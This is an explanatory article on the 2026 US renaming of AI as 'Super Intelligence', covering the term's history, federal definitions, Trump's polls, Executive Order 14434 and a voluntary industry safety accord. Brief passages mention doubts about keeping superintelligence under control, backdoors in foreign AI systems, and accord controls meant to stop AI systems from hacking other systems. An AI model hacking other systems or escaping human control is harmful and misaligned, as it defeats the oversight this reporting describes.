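# SI.gov and the Trump administration's renaming of artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence"

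## What "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" meant before the change

In October 2026 the White House moved its website on artificial intelligence (AI) from AI.gov to SI.gov. The letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the name that President Donald Trump had told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in an executive order of 29 September. On the new front page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House describes the site as "America's home for Super Intelligence policy".

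The two terms already had different meanings. "Artificial intelligence" has been the name of a research field since the 1950s, and federal law has defined it broadly since 2021. "Superintelligence", one word and lower case, means a machine that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. In *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) described Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

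### The name from Dartmouth

According to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted ten men to spend two months of the following summer studying the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody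 knew how to write the programs.

McCarthy wanted a new name partly to get away from "cybernetics", the study of feedback and control in machines and living things that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in the 1940s. *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024) quotes a later book review in which McCarthy admitted this. He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. McCarthy also wanted a name that would attract more interest. He and Shannon were editing a volume titled *Automata Studies*, and that title had stirred little excitement.

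Not everyone at the Dartmouth meeting liked the name "artificial intelligence". A history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* describes a good deal of disagreement there over what to call the field, with "cybernetics", "automata studies" and "complex information processing" among the candidates. Herbert Simon, a political scientist turned computer scientist, and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation and in Pittsburgh chose "complex information processing".

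In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Simon (1996) complained that the word "artificial" has a "pejorative air". His dictionary gave "produced by art rather than by nature" as one meaning, but its synonyms included "sham", "simulated" and "spurious". He called colored glass that looks like sapphire an artificial sapphire, and a man-made stone with the same chemistry as the natural one a synthetic sapphire. On that usage, "artificial intelligence" would mean something that looks intelligent but isn't.

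Simon asked his readers to take "artificial" only in its neutral sense, "man-made as opposed to natural". The 1955 proposal leaves some doubt about whether the field's founders meant it that way, since its verb is "simulate", and Simon noticed that his dictionary also treated simulation as a kind of pretense. McCarthy's later statements are clearer. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his answer to a hostile report on the field by the British mathematician James Lighthill, he argued that AI studies intellectual mechanisms apart from how humans or animals realize them. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he answered the question of whether AI is about simulating human intelligence with "Sometimes but not always or even usually". He defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and held that people, many animals and some machines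 have it in varying kinds and degrees. On this view, "artificial" describes where the intelligence comes from, not whether it is real.

Simon did not expect anyone to replace the name "artificial intelligence". He wrote that it "may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", and predicted that it would eventually become too idiomatic to attract "cheap rhetoric". His prediction held for more than half a century, until Trump objected to the word "artificial" in 2025.

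### The definition in federal law

Congress defined artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. Trump's order uses this definition, found in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, to define Super Intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), AI is a "machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined ...". Such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

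A bank's fraud filter shows what each part covers:

- **Machine-based system.** The filter is software on a server. A committee of human examiners doing the same job would not count. The first sentence of the definition is silent on technique, so a neural network and a much simpler statistical model both qualify. A program that consists only of hand-written rules is a harder case, because it is not obvious that it builds a model "in an automated manner", as the second sentence has it.
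- **Human-defined objectives.** People at the bank decide that the filter should catch stolen cards without blocking too many honest customers. The filter may find its own way of doing that, but the goal comes from them.
- **Predictions, recommendations or decisions.** The filter may estimate a 90% chance that a payment is fraudulent (a prediction), advise a clerk to telephone the customer (a recommendation), or block the payment itself (a decision). Any one of the three is enough.
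- **Real or virtual environments.** A customer at a shop counter whose card stops working is in a real environment, and an account balance is arguably a virtual one. Few useful outputs would fail this part.

The definition sets no threshold of ability. Legally, a poor fraud filter, a good one and a model that proves theorems are all AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made the same point about ordinary usage in November 2026. His *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* describes artificial intelligence as an umbrella term for everything from language models and chess engines to spam filters.

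The phrase about human-defined objectives is now the most dated part of the definition. Congress used wording close to that already in the AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces the OECD text. In 2023 the OECD revised it to refer to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs to account for systems that generate text and images. The American statute has neither change. Read strictly, its definition is a poor fit for systems that set their own goals, which many people have in mind when they worry about superintelligence.

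Federal law contains another definition. A 2018 defense act, excerpted in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, defines AI to include any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data. This definition emphasizes autonomy and learning more than the 2021 one does. But presidents have commonly used the 2021 definition, including Joe Biden in his October 2023 executive order on AI.

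### Superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is nearly as old as the name "artificial intelligence". In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

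McCarthy and his co-authors had already put self-improvement on their list in 1955, but they drew no conclusion like Good's. In 2007, McCarthy considered whether an AI system could bootstrap itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI. He answered "I think yes", but added that the field was not yet at a level where the process could begin.

The word "superintelligence" owes its present meaning largely to the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Under both definitions, a superintelligence must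 surpass humans (in the 1998 version, the best of them) in nearly every field. Bostrom therefore excluded chess programs, which beat every human player but can do nothing else. He left open how a superintelligence would be built and what form its advantage would take. It might think like a person but much faster, consist of a great many lesser minds working together, or think better.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work about as well as people do, whereas a superintelligence would do that work far better than any person.

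AI companies have increasingly used "superintelligence" since 2025, and not all in Bostrom's sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that developers define the word in a few different ways, though it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Meta's definition is among the strictest. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that the company means AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in late 2026, doubting that humanity could stay in control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and described tools that would speed up scientific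 discovery well beyond what people could manage alone.

Others have used the word differently or avoided it. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a program of "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. One of the main examples was a medical system that would outperform doctors at diagnosis, though Bostrom's definition would exclude a machine that was superhuman only in medicine. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, an idea close to Bostrom's.

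Parts of the federal government used the word "superintelligence" before Trump did. By October 2025, the Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office had a mission to establish a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory that would curate datasets, build large models and run automated experiments. None of that work requires a machine that surpasses the best human minds, so the looser use of the word has some precedent in government and industry. Still, all these uses imply unusual capability, which the statutory definition of AI does not. Whether any current system meets Bostrom's standard is a separate dispute.

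Spelling helps a little to tell the two apart. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's version is two capitalized words.

### Kratsios, his office and what an executive order can do

Michael Kratsios, who has publicly argued for the new name, directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress created the office in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate policy among the agencies. It is part of the Executive Office of the President, as are the budget office and the Council of Economic Advisers. OSTP cannot regulate companies, and its influence comes from its closeness to the president.

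Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at Scale AI, the data company that Wang co-founded and led before joining Meta. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). He is also the president's science adviser and an Assistant to the President. He held the latter title when he led the American delegation to a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

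An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power it exercises. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because neither gave him that power. Orders therefore contain many limiting phrases. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes one from the September 2026 order, which applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

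Within those limits, a president can largely decide what agencies call things in speeches, letters and websites. But the chapter of the U.S. Code that defines AI also provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office and a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, and only Congress can change those names in the law. Trump had already faced this restriction when he wanted to rename the Department of Defense the Department of War, so his September 2025 order made the new name a secondary title.

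An order also gives the president no authority over the words that Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies use. It may still affect companies, because the federal government is a very large customer and can write terms into its contracts. A later president can also revoke an order. Biden's 2023 AI order ran to dozens of pages and assigned work to agencies across the government, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office.

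## How Trump settled on the new name, July 2025 to September 2026

Trump has publicly complained about the word "artificial" since at least 23 July 2025, the day his administration launched its AI Action Plan, a national strategy whose stated goal is American "global technological dominance". He spoke that afternoon at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025).

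"I don't like the name artificial anything," Trump told the audience, in a passage that Hendrix quotes. He said the technology was "not artificial, it's genius", asked whether somebody could "straighten that out", and added that he meant it. Hendrix took this for one of Trump's improvised riffs, which was reasonable at the time because Trump had no other name to propose.

In December 2025, while signing an order that directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws, Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" as a new name for AI. He did not tell agencies to use it.

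When Trump came back to the idea in September 2026, AI had become a political problem for him. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) lists protests against data centers, worries about jobs, and warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, one of whom put the chance that AI destroys humanity above 10%. Trump's advisers were warning that public distrust of AI could cost Republicans seats in the November midterm elections. These pressures probably explain the timing of the campaign better than they explain Trump's complaint about the name, which was already 14 months old. Kratsios later argued openly that a new name would calm public fears.

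### Three polls in three days

On Saturday 19 September Trump wrote on Truth Social, his own social network, that many people found the words "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and "very ineloquent". He offered three replacements and asked his followers there and on X to vote. Two more votes followed on the next two days.

| Date (2026) | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 19 September | Superior, Extreme, Supreme | Truth Social, over 64,000 votes: Superior 41%, Extreme 38%, Supreme 21%. X, over 226,000 votes: Superior 41.5%, Supreme 30.7%, Extreme 27.8% |
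| Sunday 20 September | Superior, Extreme | Superior ahead on both sites |
| Monday 21 September | Super, Superior | Truth Social, over 50,000 votes: Super 65% |

The figures for Saturday and the leader in Sunday's vote come from Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). The 65% figure comes from Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

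Press accounts of the voting look contradictory because most of them mention only one of the polls. Hendrix describes the poll that opened on 19 September and offered several names. Stanciuc correctly describes a two-way vote but places it after Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September, which is almost certainly wrong. *Trump Tells U.N. He’s Renaming AI Based on a Social Media Poll* (Rashid, 2026), published on the afternoon of the speech, dates the contest between "super" and "superior" to Monday 21 September and gives "super" a 30-point win, the gap between 65% and 35%. Unless Trump ran the same contest twice and got the same margin both times, there was only one two-way vote, and he had the result before he spoke.

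"Supreme" dropped out on Sunday. Trump's explanation was that the word was "losing badly" to both of the others, "probably because of its relationship" to the Supreme Court. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) points instead to religious supporters, some of whom had objected that "God is the only Supreme Intelligence". Trump's claim about the numbers holds for Truth Social, but on X, where more than three times as many people voted, the reported count has "supreme" ahead of "extreme".

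"Superior" led the first two polls, neither of which included "super." Trump added "super" on the third day, against "superior" alone, and it won. It is unclear where he got the word. Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke the existing idea of superintelligence, and the White House did not immediately answer the question.

### Why the vote does not measure public opinion

Rashid calls Monday's poll "very unscientific". The problem is that its respondents were not drawn at random. A random sample of 50,000 Americans would have had a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The usual formula for that margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer (here 0.65) and n is the number of people asked (50,000).

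That formula holds only when respondents are chosen at random. The voters in Trump's polls were people who follow his posts and cared enough about the question to click. If only 40% of the public preferred "super", but they were three times as likely to vote as everyone else, "super" would get two votes for every one against it, or 67%. More votes would not correct this, because the extra voters would be skewed in the same way. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million mailed ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to carry 46 of the 48 states.

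On Saturday, Trump put the same question to his followers on two sites. "Extreme" got 38% on one and 27.8% on the other, and the gap for "supreme" was almost as large in the opposite direction. With this many votes, chance could explain only a fraction of a point, so the rest must come from differences between the two groups of voters, and neither group represents the American public. Some voters may not have been American, and anyone with an account on both sites could vote twice.

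None of the three polls offered the option of keeping "artificial intelligence". The 65% therefore shows which of two new names Trump's more active followers on Truth Social preferred, but not whether they wanted a new name at all.

### The speech to the United Nations

Trump announced the result to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The word "artificial", he said, "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake". He said that from then on "all United States documents and hopefully the world's" would use "the much more accurate term 'super'".

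In the speech, Trump claimed that "artificial" suggests a fake and that "super" is more accurate, but the first claim does not support the second. The complaint about "artificial" is respectable, and Herbert Simon made much the same one in 1969. But it is equally a reason to adopt "machine intelligence" or any other neutral name, and Trump never offered one. All the names he tried, from "supreme" in December to "super" in September, mean above the ordinary or at the far end of a scale. Justifying such a name takes a further argument about what the technology can do, which he did not give in the speech.

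In the speech, Trump explained his AI policy more clearly than his case for the new name. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He expected the technology to be bigger than the industrial revolution and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming, which he treats as a hoax. He conceded only that "we have to be careful".

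Trump seemed unsure how widely the new name would be adopted. "Let's see if I have any power," he told the delegates. "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't." Tech Times UK noted that the announcement did not by itself make the term the legal name for AI, even in the United States.

### What American diplomats did next

The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent an email headed "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI" to staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which runs the American missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies. Lee (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*, that Drager asked them to change every reference to artificial intelligence "in our documents and positions" and said the bureau would use "SI" in all remarks and press material from then on.

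The instruction covered one bureau, and it was unclear at first whether the rest of the department would follow. It did four weeks later, after Trump had signed the executive order. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes the later cable.

Kratsios was among the first officials to use the name abroad. On Wednesday 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, he used it in remarks to the UN Security Council at a meeting on artificial intelligence and international security. Digi.no's *Amerikanske diplomater har fått ordre om å si SI*, a Norwegian news item, also reports that the American representatives said "SI" there. The meeting's title still used the old term.

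The American position on AI at the UN was older than the new name. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to put AI under centralized control. Trump restated that position in rougher language the day before the 2026 meeting, with his line about a "globalist scheme". A diplomat who followed Drager's email would have had to change only the wording of the American position.

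### Three earlier renamings

Trump's administration had renamed things before, and the earlier cases differ in how much changed along with the name.

The Gulf of America is the clearest case of a change in name only. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Interior Department to rename the American part of the Gulf of Mexico and update the federal database of place names. The order moved no boundaries and gave no agency new responsibilities. But when the Associated Press kept writing "Gulf of Mexico", the White House shut its reporters out of some presidential events.

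Trump claimed that more was at stake with the Department of War. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Switches Back to ‘Department of War’ In Focus on Lethality* (2025) connects the order of 5 September 2025 with his effort to project a more aggressive military, and quotes him calling the new name "much more appropriate" given the state of the world. He said he would ask Congress to make the change formal but would start using the name at once. The order did not change the department's mission, legal duties, forces or chain of command, though a name can express a change of attitude that is happening anyway, and perhaps encourage it.

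The third case did involve a change of mission. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to study and test the risks of advanced AI, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out a list of tasks along with the name:

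- CAISI would test AI systems under voluntary agreements with their developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- It would assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including for hidden backdoors and malign influence.
- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

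The center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and, like the old institute, tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. But opposing foreign regulation is hard to reconcile with the mission of an institute founded to promote safety, and Lutnick presented the whole change as a break with "censorship and regulations". In an opinion piece written a month later, Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. That may overstate the contrast, given how much testing survived, but Carvao was right that more than the name had changed, as the center's list of tasks shows.

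By the same test, "Super Intelligence" was still only a label in late September 2026. Trump had told agencies to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" and had repeated his existing policy of encouraging AI. Neither his speech nor Drager's email gave any office a new task. The closest precedent was the Department of War, another name Trump put into use before Congress had agreed to it.

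## What the executive order of 29 September 2026 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the afternoon of Tuesday 29 September 2026, a week after his speech to the United Nations. The White House officially published it as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). That morning, Trump had launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to help people reach federal services (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). He then hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch to discuss the risks of AI, some hours before signing the order (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Executives of six companies also signed an accord on safety that day.

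The order changes the words that federal agencies use and gives Michael Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. The law firm Wiley concludes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order "changes federal terminology, not the substantive scope of technologies" that federal law covers.

### The reasons for the change

In the order, Trump justifies the new name by what the technology can now do. Williams (2026), in *Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence' in New Executive Order*, summarizes the argument as being that AI increasingly does more than imitate or automate particular parts of human intelligence, and that "Super Intelligence" reflects this better. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, quotes the order on the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" and reports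 the administration's argument that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the field got its name. Stanciuc reports that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released minutes after the order, adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

This is a better case than Trump made at the UN, where he said little more than that "artificial" sounds fake. But the historical part is weak, because the 1955 Dartmouth proposal already set out the goal of machines that would use language and improve themselves. The complaint about copying is stronger, because the proposal used the verb "simulate", and a program that finds a proof no mathematician had found is not copying anyone.

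An argument based on rapidly advancing capabilities supports a new name only for systems that are advancing rapidly. But the order applies the name to everything that federal law calls AI, including software that has hardly changed in 20 years.

Mills also reports that the order tells agencies to focus on uses of the technology that help the economy and improve Americans' lives. Wiley's lawyers do not list this among the order's key directives, so it is probably a statement of purpose rather than a new task.

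### What agencies must change and what they may leave alone

The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. The executive branch is also supposed to stop acknowledging the old terms where the rule applies.

Taken literally, that policy would be unworkable. Agencies carry out statutes that contain the words "artificial intelligence", and they receive letters, lawsuits and applications from people who use those words. If a citizen files a freedom-of-information request for an agency's records on "AI", an act of Congress requires the agency to answer it. Mills is surely right to take the policy to mean, in practice, that press releases, agency websites, new policy documents and official letters will drop the old words.

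The rule applies only going forward, so existing statutes, regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents keep their wording unless Congress or an agency later changes it. For example, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed less than four months before the new order, is still titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". An official who writes a press release about that order today has to call the subject Super Intelligence but cite a title that uses "Artificial Intelligence".

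The exemption makes the change much cheaper because agencies don't have to reopen thousands of contracts to replace two words. It also means both names will remain in use inside the government for years, since a regulation can stay in force for decades.

The duty to use the new name applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Presidents routinely put this phrase in orders, so Stanciuc makes too much of it in reading it as an admission that the order may not reach very far. The phrase does limit this order, though. If Congress requires a yearly report on artificial intelligence, the agency may be able to print "Super Intelligence" on the cover, but the report must still deal with whatever the statute means by artificial intelligence. An agency that writes a new regulation must also show that Congress gave it power over the subject, which is hard to do clearly without using Congress's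 words.

### Which systems count as Super Intelligence

The order defines its new term using the statutory definition of AI, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces with its legislative history. A system qualifies if it pursues objectives set by people, builds a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence some environment. Very different systems can meet this definition.

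| System | Objective that people set | Model | Output | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Keep junk out of the inbox without losing real mail | Word statistics from messages that users have marked as spam | An estimate that a message is junk, and a decision to move it | A mailbox |
| Chess program | Win under the rules of chess | A neural network that has learned to judge positions | A recommended move | A board on a screen |
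| Frontier language model (one of the most capable of its time) | Carry out a user's request within the developer's rules | A very large neural network that has learned from text and feedback | Predicted words, which may amount to advice or a decision | A conversation, or a computer that the model operates |

The spam filter is the simplest of the three, and it easily meets the order's definition of Super Intelligence. Suppose it has learned that the word "prize" appears in 20% of junk messages and 1% of real ones, and that half of all incoming mail is junk. When a message with that word arrives, the filter calculates the chance that it is junk as (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 95%, and moves it out of the inbox. The word statistics are the model, the 95% is a prediction and the move is a decision.

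The chess program qualifies too, although Nick Bostrom used chess programs as an example of what superintelligence is not. The free chess engine Stockfish fits the definition well because it now judges positions with a neural network that learned from a huge number of examples. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a less clear case because it relied largely on rules and weights that its programmers and their grandmaster advisers had set by hand. A strict reader could say that Deep Blue did not build its model "in an automated manner" and so was not Super Intelligence.

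The language model meets the test because it works by predicting which words should come next, and people use its output as advice or let it act for them. It fits slightly less well than the spam filter because the American definition does not list "content" as an output. A future system that chose its own goals might not fit at all, in which case the federal government's term "Super Intelligence" would exclude a system that most people would call superintelligent, while still covering the spam filter.

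Wiley's lawyers write that Super Intelligence "encompasses" the statutory definition, which could mean the label covers more. Stanciuc describes the two as identical. The difference matters little for now, because the order attaches no new legal duty to the label.

The other federal definition of AI, in the 2018 defense act, is a bigger complication. Congress used it in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI. The 2018 definition and the order's overlap heavily but not completely. A robot that follows hand-written rules in unpredictable surroundings, without much human oversight, meets the 2018 definition but may not meet the order's. If an agency retitles its AI inventory as an "SI inventory", the title will refer to the order's definition, while the law requiring the inventory uses the 2018 one.

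### Two vocabularies

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale outside the executive branch. Wiley's lawyers warn of trouble if federal terminology diverges from that of international standards, industry best practices, state laws, corporate governance frameworks and compliance programs, all of which use the term "AI". Texas has a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, the European Union has its AI Act, and companies seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Mills expects the greatest difficulty for government contractors and firms that work under both federal and foreign rules.

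An invented example shows how it could go wrong. A company sorts incoming mail for a federal agency, using software much like the spam filter above. Its old contract contains this clause:

> The contractor shall not use artificial intelligence, as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), to process agency records without written approval.

The company asked for approval and got it. The order leaves this clause alone. When the contract runs out, the agency invites bids for a new one, and its staff, following the order, write:

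> The contractor shall disclose all Super Intelligence used in performing this contract.

The new clause doesn't define "Super Intelligence". The company's engineers use their industry's usual meaning, a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. They don't have one, so the company answers "none". The agency meant the order's definition, which covers the mail sorter. The difference matters because a contractor that knowingly gives the government false answers can face heavy penalties.

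The agency would point out that the president has defined the term publicly and that its staff had to use it. The company would reply that he defined it for the purposes of his order, that the contract does not mention the order, and that specialists use the term differently. American courts often resolve ambiguities in a government contract against the government, which drafted it. But they also expect bidders to ask about obvious ambiguities, and this one is probably obvious after so much publicity. The company would have a reasonable argument but might well lose.

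The problem is worse if one contract contains both clauses, because readers of legal documents normally assume that different words mean different things. If a contract restricts "artificial intelligence" in one paragraph and "Super Intelligence" in another, someone could argue that the second is a special, more powerful kind.

One sentence would prevent all this: "In this contract, 'Super Intelligence' and 'artificial intelligence' both mean a system described in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)." The problem the lawyers raise is therefore real, but careful drafting would mostly solve it. Wiley's lawyers expect the new term to spread to solicitations, guidance and procurement papers, and someone has to remember to include a sentence like that each time. Companies whose staff or software search federal notices for "artificial intelligence" also have to start searching for the new name.

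Searching for "SI" alone will not help much, because the abbreviation already stands for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that publishes the American guides to those units, also writes the government's voluntary standards for AI.

### The 60-day task

Only Congress can remove the mismatch between federal documents and federal law. Trump called on it to write the new name into law, Basu reports. The order directed Kratsios to consult other agencies and, within sixty days of the signing (by 28 November 2026), submit proposed legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence, along with recommendations for applying it throughout the executive branch.

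Kratsios can only propose a new definition, so Williams overstates his power by saying he will determine whether the government needs a new or expanded one. According to Mills, the proposal had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing one.

If Congress kept the present definition and changed only the name, federal statutes and documents would use the same term again. A spam filter would still count as Super Intelligence, but now by statute. Federal usage would also differ even more from everyone else's, since states and foreign governments would have no reason to adopt the new name. Mills thinks the split would then become a structural problem for companies, not just a matter of how agencies communicate.

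An expanded definition could change what the law covers. For example, if Congress dropped the requirement that people set the objectives, every program, grant and duty that depends on the definition might also cover systems that choose their own goals. That could be a sensible fix, but it would be a policy change and would deserve debate as one.

Congress could also replace the definition with one that requires a high level of ability. The name would then fit much better, and Trump's reasons for choosing it would apply to the systems it covers. But most of what agencies now call SI would no longer qualify, and Congress would still need a term for the rest, most obviously "artificial intelligence".

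Wiley's lawyers guess that the proposal will be based on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it, he restated American opposition to international governance of AI, promoted economic growth and scientific discovery through SI, and described American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement. A definition has to settle whether a particular system counts as SI, and these policies give little help with that. The lawyers also list laws that might need adapting to a change, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the authorizations for AI standards work and for research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

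### The accord

The executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

Press reports disagree about which document carries the six executives' signatures. Stanciuc describes two pages that Trump posted on Truth Social as part of the executive order, with his signature and those of the executives on the second page. But Basu and Williams link to the same post and identify it as the accord, and the headline of *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) calls the accord "separate". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry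 accord* (Robles, 2026) also treats them as two documents. The signatures are on the accord. An executive order needs only the president's signature. The two documents are easy to confuse because the pages Trump posted carried the subtitle "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence", which is also the title of the order.

Despite its name, the accord is about safety and not vocabulary. Basu describes it as a deliberately light-touch pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards, so the remaining layer is presumably the controls themselves. In more detail, the companies promised:

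- to run internal controls on their frontier models, with monitoring and a process for fixing what goes wrong, including controls to stop AI systems from hacking other systems;
- to have independent outsiders assess whether those processes work and whether the models operate as intended;
- to have their boards oversee the risks, among them cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Some of this had a precedent in July 2023, when Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies made a promise to the Biden administration, also voluntary, to have outside experts test their models before release. The role for company boards is newer.

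Trump accurately called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. If a signatory skipped its outside assessment next year, the accord would not empower an agency to fine it or a judge to order the assessment. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, both describe it as voluntary. Trump's phrase "tremendous self-policing" is closer to the truth than his claim that the accord is "almost like a constitution", because the American Constitution is law, and courts strike down acts of Congress that violate it.

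Employees, investors and journalists can still hold a company to a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company whose claims deceive consumers, although it would be hard to build such a case on a document this general. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. But on the day itself, according to Robles, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

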